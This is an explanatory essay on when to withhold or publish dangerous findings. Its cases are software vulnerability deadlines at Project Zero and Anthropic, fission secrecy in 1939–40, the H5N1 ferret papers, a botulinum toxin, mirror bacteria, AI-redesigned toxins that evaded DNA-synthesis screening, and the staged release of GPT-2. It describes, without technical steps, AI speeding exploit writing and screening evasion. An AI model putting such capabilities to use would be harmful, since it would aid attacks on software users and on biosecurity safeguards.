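| Private report | The vendor can start work on a patch | Nothing, unless someone leaks the report |
| Early notice that a flaw exists | Companies that build on the software can prepare | A hint about where to look |
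| Patch | Users who install it are safe from this flaw | The changed code, which they can compare with the old code |
| Public notice of the patch | Users learn that they should install it soon | Confirmation that the change matters |
| Technical details | Anyone can check the patch and look for similar flaws | Less work when attacking people who haven't installed it |

According to Project Zero (2019), attackers quickly work out the full details of a flaw by studying its patch, even if the vendor and the researcher try to withhold those details. Most defenders don't have time for this analysis, so withholding the details after a patch is released can leave them knowing less than attackers do.

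### The case for full disclosure

Locksmiths had this argument in the nineteenth century. In 1851 Alfred Charles Hobbs, an American locksmith, picked two of the most trusted English locks in London. Some people thought discussing such weaknesses in public would teach burglars how to pick locks. Others replied that burglars already knew the weaknesses, and that honest customers needed to know about them because they relied on the locks.

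Google (2010) summarized the debate over when to disclose software flaws. Supporters of full disclosure say that attackers may already be using a flaw, so researchers should publish it immediately. Users can then protect themselves, perhaps by switching the program off, and the vendor is under pressure to fix the flaw quickly. Supporters of coordinated disclosure say that publishing a flaw before there is a patch puts users at unnecessary risk. Google found no consensus on which policy was safer.

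Some evidence supports the complaint that vendors ignore private reports. Project Zero says that for over a decade before the team existed, its researchers had let vendors choose when details of a flaw were published. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. A vendor has little reason to spend money fixing a flaw its customers don't know about.

It is harder to find out whether attackers already know about a flaw, because they don't announce it. For *Before We Knew It* (2012), Bilge and Dumitras, who worked at the antivirus company Symantec, searched its records of the files that 11 million computers had downloaded. They looked for malicious files that exploited flaws which had since become public, and checked whether any had appeared before the public knew. They found 18 such attacks, 11 of which the industry had missed. According to Dark Reading's *Zero-Day Attacks Long-Lived,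 Presage Mass Exploitation*, these lasted between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, and 312 days on average.

Those figures support telling people early, since users were under attack for months without knowing it. But The Register (2012) quotes the researchers' finding that the number of attacks grew by "up to five orders of magnitude" after disclosure, or as much as 100,000 times. Before disclosure, a few attackers had been using these flaws against selected targets, and afterwards many more people joined in.

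The study can't settle the dispute, because the largest increase isn't typical and the researchers counted attacks rather than the harm they did. A quiet attack on one ministry can matter more than thousands of attempts on home computers. The researchers also began with flaws that attackers had used, so their results can't be used to estimate how likely it is that someone besides the finder knows about a newly discovered flaw. A RAND Corporation study of more than 200 undisclosed flaws, described in *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017), suggests that a flaw can go undetected for years.

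### What the deadlines achieved

A deadline is a compromise between these positions, because the vendor gets a head start but can't delay indefinitely. It seems to have worked well for Project Zero. By July 2025 the team had applied its 90-day deadline to 2,131 flaws and had published only 95 before users could get a patch. Since February 2015, when the team introduced the 14-day extension, vendors had fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 within the extension. One vendor responded 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled how often it released security updates.

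These are the team's own figures, and there is no comparison group of vendors without a deadline, so some vendors might have improved anyway. The team also accepts that some vendors put its reports ahead of those without deadlines, so part of the improvement may have come from leaving other flaws unfixed for longer. It argues that more researchers should set deadlines. That would make vendors less likely to neglect other researchers' reports, but it wouldn't give them more programmers to fix the flaws.

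The team extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases. One was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in computer processors, which stayed private for 216 days. Strictness is useful because a vendor that expects an extension has less reason to hurry. If a vendor said it wouldn't fix a flaw, the team published the details immediately, so a vendor couldn't gain time by calling a report invalid.

Project Zero argued that publishing an unpatched flaw makes little difference to attackers in the short run. A single flaw is usually only one part of a working attack, and people with the skill to build the rest could generally find another flaw. The argument also concerned only a handful of cases. It was reasonable while few people had only some of the skills needed for an attack, and while vendors fixed more than 95% of flaws on time. It becomes weaker if either condition changes.

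A vendor can also meet a deadline with a patch that doesn't work. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, normally gave vendors 120 days. According to TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022), the programme cut this to 30 to 90 days for flaws left by a failed patch, because it kept paying for the same bugs. The existence of a patch is therefore a less definite condition than it seems, because someone has to check that the patch works.

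### Announcing a flaw without describing it

A patch often has to pass through several companies before it protects anyone. When a chip maker corrects the software for its chip, each phone maker has to build the correction into its own update, which the phone's owner then has to install. Willis (2025) called the phone maker's delay the "upstream patch gap" and announced a trial to shorten it. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero would publish the vendor's name, the product, the report date and the deadline. A phone maker that saw its chip supplier named could ask about the flaw at once.

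Willis denied that publishing these notices would help attackers, saying the team would release nothing that would materially help anyone find a flaw. A single notice reveals little, because the notices are routine and everyone in the field already assumes that complicated software has flaws. But a list of notices shows where skilled researchers are finding them. On 3 November 2026 Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed 44 reports still within their deadlines, and about two-thirds of them concerned one company's image software. That concentration is a better hint than any single notice, particularly for someone with an AI system that can search the same code.

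The page also shows how little anyone knows about the second half of the readiness condition. Project Zero can tell when a vendor has finished a patch, but usually not when people have it. One column gives the first date on which an ordinary user's device is known to have been safe, and the entry is "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 reports from 2026 that had been fixed. Even a known date shows only when the first device was protected, not when most were.

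In a comment on Schneier's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), a reader, Ian McKellar, objected that Google isn't neutral, because it benefits when people lose confidence in competitors' products. He wanted Google to hold itself to the same standard, and the tracker shows that it does to some extent. Six reports had passed their deadlines without a fix, and five of them concerned Google's own Pixel phones or Android system, with the oldest dating from 17 March. The list doesn't look designed to embarrass rivals, although it also shows that having the researchers and the programmers in one company doesn't guarantee a quick patch.

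### More flaws than people can fix

All these arrangements were based on the assumption that finding a flaw was slow, skilled work. Silvanovich (2026) reports in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and attributes the increase to large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots.

The AI company Anthropic uses its own models to search for flaws in open-source software, much of it maintained by volunteers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces the company's figures for 22 May 2026, when it had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of 97 patches. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). The proportion of reported flaws known to be patched had doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number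 without a known patch had tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,450.

Maintainers are clearly falling behind, though the backlog isn't quite as bad as it looks. Many of the reports were recent, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without telling anyone. The company sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some of those may be false alarms.

Reports also wait in a queue before they reach maintainers. Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%, but only 1,862 of those had gone to maintainers. The firms' total includes some flaws that other people had already reported, but Anthropic says that many confirmed flaws remain unreported because it and its partners lack the capacity. In effect, the company is keeping those flaws secret. Sending every report at once wouldn't solve this, because a report doesn't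 protect anybody if the volunteer who receives it has no time to read it. By May some maintainers were already asking for a slower pace.

Outsiders have trouble judging these numbers. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, thought there was "something fishy" about data in which almost nothing had been patched. He also complained that the company expected people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in the figures, since they help advertise models it sells.

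Its public ledger partly addresses his point. For each finding, the company publishes a hash, a string of characters calculated from the text of the report. Nobody can work back from the hash to the report, but changing a word of the report would give a different hash. When the company later publishes the report, anyone can calculate its hash and check that it matches the one in the ledger. The dates in the ledger come from the company's own records, though, and nobody can tell from a hash whether the flaw is serious. The method takes little work, and a government agency could use it to record its reasons for secrecy and reveal them later.

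### Rediscovery and the speed of attack

AI also makes it more likely that someone else will find a flaw while the vendor is working on it. Google pays outside researchers who report flaws in its products, and Google's *Expanding Transparency* says that the company now gets 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. Part of that increase must come from people sending more reports of every kind, so it doesn't measure the chance that a second person will find a given flaw. But the increase is hard to explain unless many people are finding the same flaws.

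The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how Himanshu Anand, a security researcher, reported a serious flaw in an online shop in April 2026 and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. He asked how many others had found it and kept quiet. In the gun safe model, thieves took two years on average to find the trick. If honest people are finding a flaw about twice a week, withholding its details for 90 days probably doesn't keep it secret.

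Independent discovery can also defeat an agreement to withhold a flaw, even if everyone who made the agreement keeps it. In a second case, a researcher who had found a flaw in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, agreed with the organizations that distribute it to say nothing for five days while they prepared patches. Other people who had independently found the same kind of flaw published it within hours, before any of the distributors had a patch ready. Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

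Attackers can also work backwards from patches faster. Anand took some newly released patches for a popular web framework and, with a language model's help, had a working attack in 30 minutes. He says this used to take experienced people days. Silvanovich treats the time between a patch and an attack as zero, while calling this an imperfect model. Anand's result is one expert's demonstration and Silvanovich's figure is a planning assumption, so neither shows when criminals begin to attack real users, which Bilge and Dumitras measured. Faster attacks are still worrying because, as Anthropic notes, much of the real harm comes from flaws that are already public but patched on only some devices.

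### Shorter deadlines

On 13 November 2026 Project Zero began publishing a flaw's details 90 days after reporting it, regardless of whether or when the vendor releases a patch. The limit will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Willis (2020) had introduced a similar rule as a trial, partly in the hope that more users would install patches. Silvanovich is bringing it back because she thinks the extra 30 days in the old policy no longer protect anyone and give users a false sense of secrecy.

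The new rule gives some users more time to install a patch and others less. If a vendor releases a patch on day 47, the details now come out on day 90 instead of day 77. If it releases the patch on day 83, users have a week to install it instead of 30 days. Once the limit is 30 days, the team would publish both flaws before a patch was available. The November tracker lists 57 fixed reports. Vendors fixed only 19 of them within 30 days, and the median was 42 days. Those vendors had a 90-day deadline and could presumably have worked faster, but the figures also exclude reports that were still unfixed.

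Three days later, Anthropic announced in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that it would shorten its disclosure timeline from 90 days to 30 for the most serious flaws and 45 for the rest, for reports made from 1 January 2027. The company gave the same main reason, that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. It will still normally wait 30 days after a patch before sharing full details.

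The two organizations therefore disagree about whether the 30-day delay is useful. It does not stop an attacker who can read a patch with an AI system's help, but it may slow less capable attackers who need the explanation, and there are usually more of them. As AI systems make patches easier to read, fewer attackers should need the explanation, while defenders will still lose a month in which they could have checked the patch. Project Zero seems likely to be right eventually, but perhaps not yet for every kind of software.

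They also disagree about severity. Silvanovich refuses to take it into account because a serious flaw is no more likely than a minor one to be discovered. That is true, but the expected harm also depends on what an attacker can do with the flaw. High severity makes a patch more urgent and publishing without one more dangerous, so it doesn't clearly favour a short or a long deadline.

Project Zero's publication dates also no longer depend on whether it thinks a flaw is fixed. Settling that question with a vendor could take several rounds of messages per report, which was manageable for a few flaws a year but not for several a week. In effect, the team has replaced a readiness condition with a set date, which it can apply automatically and vendors can't dispute.

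The team is shortening the limit gradually because vendors said a sudden change could expose unfixed flaws to attackers. They also said it could cause less severe flaws with deadlines to be fixed before worse ones without deadlines, and lead some vendors to give up on deadlines they couldn't meet. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, expects software maintainers to "burn out and give up". The same article reports that one security company had counted 100,000 new flaws in 2026, more than twice the total for 2025.

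Hutchins has identified the weak point in the case for short deadlines. A deadline works by making delay embarrassing, which can move a company that has programmers but would rather use them on something else. It doesn't give a volunteer more free time. The old reassurance about publishing unpatched flaws also depended on there being only a few. If Anthropic published even a quarter of the reported flaws that had no known patch in November, it would be publishing more than 1,100, over ten times as many as Project Zero published without a patch in its first eleven years.

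Anthropic says it will include a suggested patch where it can, agree on a pace with maintainers before sending them large numbers of reports, and negotiate more time for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure. These measures address the shortage of people to write and check patches. An AI system that can find a flaw can often help fix it, but someone still has to check that the fix doesn't break anything.

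OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) instead left timelines open-ended by default, while reserving the right to publish. This helps a volunteer who needs four months to fix a flaw, but it equally helps a company that would rather never fix it. Before Project Zero, researchers who set no deadline often waited more than six months for a fix. A better rule would set a short deadline for vendors with paid security staff and give volunteers longer if they reply and say what they still have to do.

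## Scientific results with destructive uses

Scientists who hold back a dangerous result often have no countermeasure to wait for, so it is hard for them to say when the wait should end. The decision is easier for someone who finds a flaw in a program, because they can usually report it to people who can fix it. Physicists faced the harder problem in 1939, when they realized that uranium might be used to make a bomb, with Europe about to go to war.

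### Szilard's request

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had been worrying about nuclear weapons since 1933, as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*. He thought that if a particle striking an atom's nucleus released two more, those might strike other nuclei and set off a chain reaction. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Britain's leading physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time. They also suspected that he had patented the idea to make money.

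In January 1939 news that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them reached New York, where Szilard now lived. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on this secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down a remote possibility and Szilard by assuming it was real.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival team in Paris. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled telling Joliot that nobody should publish if splitting uranium released neutrons. The letter Weart describes was much weaker. In it, Szilard wrote that physicists might need to take some steps, and that he would send a cable if they agreed on any. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March the French team published its finding that splitting uranium does release neutrons.

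Fermi and Szilard had independently found the same thing and already sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. Szilard and another refugee, Edward Teller, outvoted Fermi, so he asked the journal to hold the papers back. When the French note appeared, Fermi thought there was no secret left. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published how many neutrons fission released, and a chain reaction depends on that number.

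At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled the French with a detailed plan. Authors would still send their papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit for being first, but the journals wouldn't print them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would get copies. This would go on until everyone was certain that publishing would do no harm. That condition could not be met, because nobody could ever be certain of that.

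Joliot refused because he disliked secrecy on principle and worried that a team that came second would struggle to get money for nuclear power. He also doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Even if they all did, he thought copies would reach Germany and the Soviet Union. He had also seen an American news release that wrongly reported that a team in Washington had beaten his to the discovery.

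Two prominent British physicists had agreed to back the plan, the Washington team had promised to cooperate, and the editor of the *Physical Review* was helping. But Joliot expected somebody to break the pact, so he broke it himself. This was the unilateralist's curse, made worse by poor communication. Weart suggests that the French might have found the plan more believable if Fermi or another leading scientist had written to them.

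In April 1939 French physicists published an estimate of the number of neutrons released per fission. The estimate was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. German scientists wrote to their education ministry and their war office, and a British physicist decided to warn his own government. Publication therefore helped start official research on both sides of the coming war.

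### What the physicists withheld in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans kept publishing. Szilard withheld his paper on how to build a reactor. He asked a US government committee to organize secrecy, but an admiral only suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Szilard had also proposed extra pay for young physicists, who would be giving up their chance to make a reputation.

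In the spring of 1940, Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon would work well in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish this, but he agreed after George Pegram, a senior colleague, asked too. Later that year, German scientists made their own measurements and wrongly concluded that carbon was unsuitable. They turned instead to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never got enough of.

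This is good evidence that withholding a result can matter, because the Germans might have recognized their mistake if the figure had been published. Weart says only that the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed". He also mentions that withholding the figure may also have held back French and British scientists, who had passed over carbon too and might have corrected their mistake if they had seen it.

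In June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two physicists at Berkeley who hadn't realized that their work could lead to a material for bombs. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was already writing to journal editors, asking them to send papers on fission to his committee before printing them. The members reviewed the papers by post, approved harmless ones for publication and showed the rest only to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected the withheld papers to be published eventually, with their original dates, but he set no deadline.

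Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without a law or any help from the government. Breit had proposed much the same arrangement that Joliot had rejected a year earlier. But Breit had an official position at the National Academy of Sciences, and the German army had just defeated France. One leading physicist told Breit he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier.

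### The Soviet physicist who noticed the silence

The silence was a signalling hazard. Georgii Flerov, a Soviet physicist, noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics. He concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet one. Breit's committee was still approving some harmless papers, but evidently too few to hide the gap.

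Flerov's letter probably would not have made a difference by itself, according to a review in The New York Review of Books of the historian David Holloway's book on the Soviet bomb. Spies had already done more. Holloway says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that a secret British report concluding a bomb was possible reached Moscow in October 1941. Nobody acted on it at first, partly because the head of the secret police suspected a trap. Stalin approved a research project in September 1942.

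Holloway also describes a paper published before the silence was complete. In it, Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in England, gave a method for calculating how much material a chain reaction needs. He later wrote that he had wondered whether to publish it. He and a colleague used the method to persuade the British government that a bomb was practical, and two Soviet physicists used the paper for their own calculation. Physicists in several countries were working along the same lines, so secrecy could slow a rival but probably couldn't have stopped one as capable as the Soviet Union.

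### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that is highly dangerous to people but doesn't spread easily among them. In 2011 two laboratories reported modified versions that passed through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin sent one to *Nature*.

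The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, reviewed both papers and recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but omit the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. NIH's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* calls this recommendation unprecedented. In *Adaptations of Avian Flu Virus Are a Cause for Concern* (Berns and Casadevall, 2012), members of the board explained that they had found the potential harm to be "of unusually high magnitude" and to outweigh the benefits of full publication.

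The board still wanted the details to be available to scientists with a good reason to see them, since the details might help them recognize a dangerous virus in wild birds. But nobody had a way to decide who qualified and get the details to them.

In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together 22 experts, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, who wanted to publish. The group's statement, reprinted in The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012), called redaction "not viable" for the two papers because it would be too hard to set up a system quickly under so many countries' laws. The experts agreed that the papers should be published in full later. They also agreed on a longer pause in experiments of this kind, according to CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012).

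Export laws were one obstacle to sharing the redacted parts. They applied once information had to be withheld for security reasons, and CTV News reported that they would have made such sharing impossible. Publishing everything was therefore easier than giving the details only to a few foreign laboratories that were watching for the virus. CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* reports that the Dutch government, meanwhile, was looking into whether it could use its own export controls to stop Fouchier's paper.

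### The board changes its mind

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions. All voting members supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific corrections (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012).

The majority thought that neither paper would help anyone do harm in the near future, because the modified viruses didn't appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. They also thought the details could help health officials track the virus and choose vaccines, and that other countries might stop cooperating if the United States seemed to be hiding useful information.

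The minority thought Fouchier's virus did appear to have both properties and that his paper could be misused immediately. They also doubted the benefits, because existing surveillance couldn't detect such a virus in time, and because looking for laboratory mutations might distract people from those arising in nature. The two groups had read the same manuscript and questioned the same author, but they disagreed about what the virus could do. An outside reviewer without their training would have had little chance of settling the disagreement.

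In a leaked letter, one of the six, Michael Osterholm, accused officials of choosing the agenda and speakers to get the result they wanted (CIDRAP, *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*, 2012). If he was right, the vote deserves less weight, because all eighteen voters had heard the same one-sided briefing. He also said the board had "just kicked the can down the road", because Fouchier had further results that weren't in the paper. The board recommended leaving such information out.

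One member said afterwards that the board would have preferred redaction to full publication. But there was no way to share the details selectively, so redaction would have kept them from health officials as well as from criminals. The twelve members who supported full publication therefore did not necessarily think it was the best possible outcome.

Both papers appeared in full in May and June 2012, according to CIDRAP's *WHO offers some guidance on risky H5N1 studies*, about six months after the board had asked for cuts. The delay produced a clearer account of Fouchier's results, including that his virus hadn't killed ferrets that caught it through the air, but no countermeasure. In March, the US government issued a new policy requiring funders to look early for dangers in research that could be used for good or harm. The board agreed with this approach because many people in a laboratory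 already know what a paper contains by the time it is ready to print.

### The toxin that already had an antitoxin

Botulinum toxin is the most poisonous substance known. In October 2013 scientists in California announced what they took to be the first new type in about forty years, found in a case of infant botulism. According to KNKX (2014), they said the available treatments couldn't neutralize it. CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details* reports that they meant to keep its genetic sequence secret until someone had developed an effective antitoxin.

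Other laboratories needed the toxin's sequence or a sample to find out whether the existing antitoxin really failed, which complicates the seemingly excellent rule of withholding the sequence until an effective antitoxin exists.

The toxin turned out to be a hybrid of two known types. Scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that the existing antitoxin protected mice against it, and studies with nerve cells also suggested that the antitoxin worked. Connecticut Public's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) reported that the antitoxin in the government's emergency stockpile would work. The California scientists had used a different product, made for the Defense Department. Susan Maslanka, who later studied the toxin, told CIDRAP that that product may have been less potent, though she called this a guess.

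Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration published the sequence in December 2014, about fourteen months after the announcement. They knew the CDC had found that the antitoxin worked, although no journal had yet reported this. The condition had therefore been met, but only because the antitoxin had existed from the start.

The secrecy protected people from very little, and it probably prolonged a false alarm. WFDD's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* describes the criticism that other laboratories could have settled the question sooner, since they settled it quickly once they had access. Like Godwin's silent reformer, the California scientists made it hard for anyone to correct them. Their caution was reasonable if they trusted their own test, but they could have had a second laboratory repeat it in confidence before announcing that no treatment existed.

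### A warning about mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, left-handed and right-handed, and life on Earth uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. In December 2024 a group of scientists warned against making one. Immune systems might not recognize it, and the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to eat it, so it could spread through people, animals and plants.

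Some of the researchers who warned about mirror life had worked towards creating it before deciding against it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. They described the danger in detail but wanted to hold back the research. As with any attention hazard, the warning could have given somebody the idea. But BBC Science Focus reports estimates that the technical problems would take another 10 to 30 years to solve, so a reader with bad intentions could not act on the warning for a long time.

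Secrecy would also have defeated the warning's purpose. Ruslan Medzhitov, an immunologist who helped write it, told the American Association of Immunologists that "everyone needs to agree on how to proceed" (AAI, 2025). Scientists and funders can't agree to avoid something they have never heard of. A private message would have reached the laboratories the group already knew about but missed the student who might start such a project in 2035.

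Publishing also let other experts point out where the group might be wrong. Perrin, an immunologist, complained in the same article that the warning included too little about how the immune system might respond and how many existing drugs might help. If he is right, mirror bacteria are less dangerous than the group believes. The California scientists would have benefited from similar criticism in 2013.

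People disagree more about where the research should stop. A United Nations University brief rates the risks from mirror molecules as low and those from self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high". Some chemists want to develop mirror molecules as medicines, and banning them would give up real benefits to block one early step towards a mirror bacterium. *Mirror Life* (2025) notes that *Nature* ran a commentary that September on whether to stop research on mirror-image molecular biology.

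In 2026 the discussion was continuing, and no group was known to be trying to make mirror bacteria. The National Academies published the proceedings of a workshop on the risks, benefits and possible rules. Several American funders have said they won't pay for attempts to make mirror life. But at the end of 2025 the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which members of the original group use to organize meetings, warned that other kinds of research could accidentally make mirror life easier to create. NTI's *Risky Business* proposes that suppliers check who is buying specialized materials and that funders restrict money for the riskiest work. The warning has brought attention and time to act, but few of these measures are binding yet.

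### AI-designed toxins and DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has asked for something dangerous. In October 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft, working with the protein designer David Baker, used AI to rewrite the genetic code for a known toxin and tested the new sequences on four companies' screening software. The Tech (2025) reports that nearly all the sequences passed. The researchers brought a paper about this to a workshop, where a White House biosecurity official told them they probably didn't want to distribute it.

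They followed his advice and treated the problem much as Project Zero treats a software flaw. The group worked with the developers of four screening programs, who corrected their software before the public heard about the weakness. The results came out two years later, in October 2025, in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues). According to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), the original programs failed to flag hundreds of potentially dangerous sequences. After the correction, an average of 3% still got through, according to Live Science's *AI can now be used to design brand-new viruses*.

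That doesn't mean 3% of the designs were working toxins. In a separate study using harmless proteins, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025), *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, found that current AI tools can't reliably rewrite a protein so that it evades screening and still works. Better tools could change that, so the companies will have to keep updating their software.

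Horvitz recalled "an obvious tension in the air" among the scientists who reviewed the paper for *Science*. Other researchers needed the data to check the results, but someone could also use them to look for ways around the correction. The authors and the journal settled on tiered access. Anyone can read the paper, but a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), controls the sensitive data and software, which the authors sorted into tiers by how dangerous they are.

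Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently, which gives the company less influence over the committee than a grant it could cancel each year. Microsoft believes the scheme was the first use of tiered access for hazardous information to be formally endorsed by a leading journal.

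This is close to what the advisory board asked for in 2012. The experts in Geneva had two days to discuss a system for papers already awaiting publication, while Horvitz and his colleagues had two years. They still have to show that their scheme treats people fairly. A committee looking for "legitimate scientists" can easily approve a professor at a famous university, but will find it harder to judge an unknown researcher who suspects that the published results are wrong.

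### Rediscovery, leaks and countermeasures

| Case | What scientists held back, and from whom | Until when | Who decided | What the delay achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | Papers on reactors and bomb materials, from all but a small circle | No set date | Physicists and journal editors | It may have left German scientists with a mistaken figure |
| H5N1 flu | Experimental details, from the public | May and June 2012 | The advisory board, the US government and the journals | Clearer papers, but no countermeasure |
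| Botulinum toxin | The genetic sequence, from other laboratories | December 2014 | The discoverers | Very little, and it probably prolonged a false alarm |
| Mirror life | The research itself | Indefinitely | Scientists and funders | Time to agree on rules |
| AI-designed toxins | The whole study, from the public, then the sensitive data from anyone without approval | October 2025 for the study, open-ended for the data | The authors, *Science* and IBBIS | Corrected software before publication |

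Two teams found within weeks of each other that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Two teams were also working on airborne H5N1 at about the same time, using well-known techniques. In both cases a third team could probably have followed. The botulinum toxin came from a single patient, so others were much less likely to rediscover it. It was therefore easy to keep secret, though there was little point in doing so. Someone with skill and a good AI system could probably repeat much of the screening study, so withholding its data mainly hinders people who couldn't do the work themselves.

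A rule against all leaks would treat two very different cases alike. In the most damaging leak, a spy inside a government passed on the British report on the bomb, after official secrecy had replaced the physicists' own pact. The public learned something useful from Osterholm's letter about how the board had reached its decision, although the letter also revealed that Fouchier had more results.

Delay clearly worked for the screening study, where the researchers could build a countermeasure in secret and then test it. The physicists of 1940 had no countermeasure, but they didn't need one because they were in a race with Germany, and each month in which Germany fell further behind helped in itself. That argument depends on knowing who the rival is and expecting the race to end, so it doesn't apply to a flu virus, which anyone might misuse in any year.

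Governments have increasingly tried to control dangerous experiments before there is a result to withhold. In May 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which includes some experiments that make a virus more infectious or more deadly, until the government had written a new policy. He also ordered a revision of the rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA. The US government had helped pay for both 2011 flu studies, so a funding rule could have stopped them. But that would also have kept scientists from learning that H5N1 might evolve to spread between mammals, and a funding rule can't stop a company or a foreign laboratory that pays for its own research.

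## Restricted and staged release of AI models

A company that has built a dangerous AI model can let people use it without handing it over, an option Fouchier didn't have with his paper on bird flu. Similarly, an engineer who knows how to open a gun safe could sell that service instead of publishing the method. She would check the receipts of owners who had forgotten their codes, then open their safes in a back room so that they didn't learn how she did it. If burglars began to bring forged receipts, she could stop offering the service.

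### Using a model without having it

A company can restrict access to an AI model by hosting it. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training that make it run, stay on computers the company controls, and users send requests over the internet. The company can charge for each request, keep records, refuse some kinds of work, ban a customer or switch the model off.

If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model in private. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer then permanently loses control over the model. Users can remove the safeguards, and copies keep circulating even if the developer regrets the release.

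Hosting a model lets a company correct some mistakes by cutting off access, but it doesn't undo harm already done or take back what users have learned. If a criminal uses a hosted model to write ten working attacks before the company bans him, he still has the attacks. Someone could also steal the weights and run the model themselves.

A more worrying difference between models and facts is that a model can do much of the work for someone who understands very little, while a reader has to understand a paper on flu before he can misuse it. The people in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", who gain most from a publication, can therefore be much less skilled when the publication is a capable model.

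### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. The company withheld the full model and released a much smaller version, citing "concerns about malicious applications" in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) gives fake news stories as an example of the misuse people feared. According to MIT Technology Review, some AI researchers thought withholding the model was a smart precaution, while others thought it was a publicity stunt.

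In May 2019 OpenAI turned its decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model into a staged release. It had already published a version with 124 million parameters (the individual numbers in the model's weights). It released a version with 355 million that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. In August OpenAI said it might change the plan if a research partner found something worrying or if people used the version already out maliciously, but it didn't say how much misuse would be enough.

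OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 gave researchers time to measure the effect of each step. In a survey, people rated the credibility of text written by three versions of the model. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small difference between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the full model.

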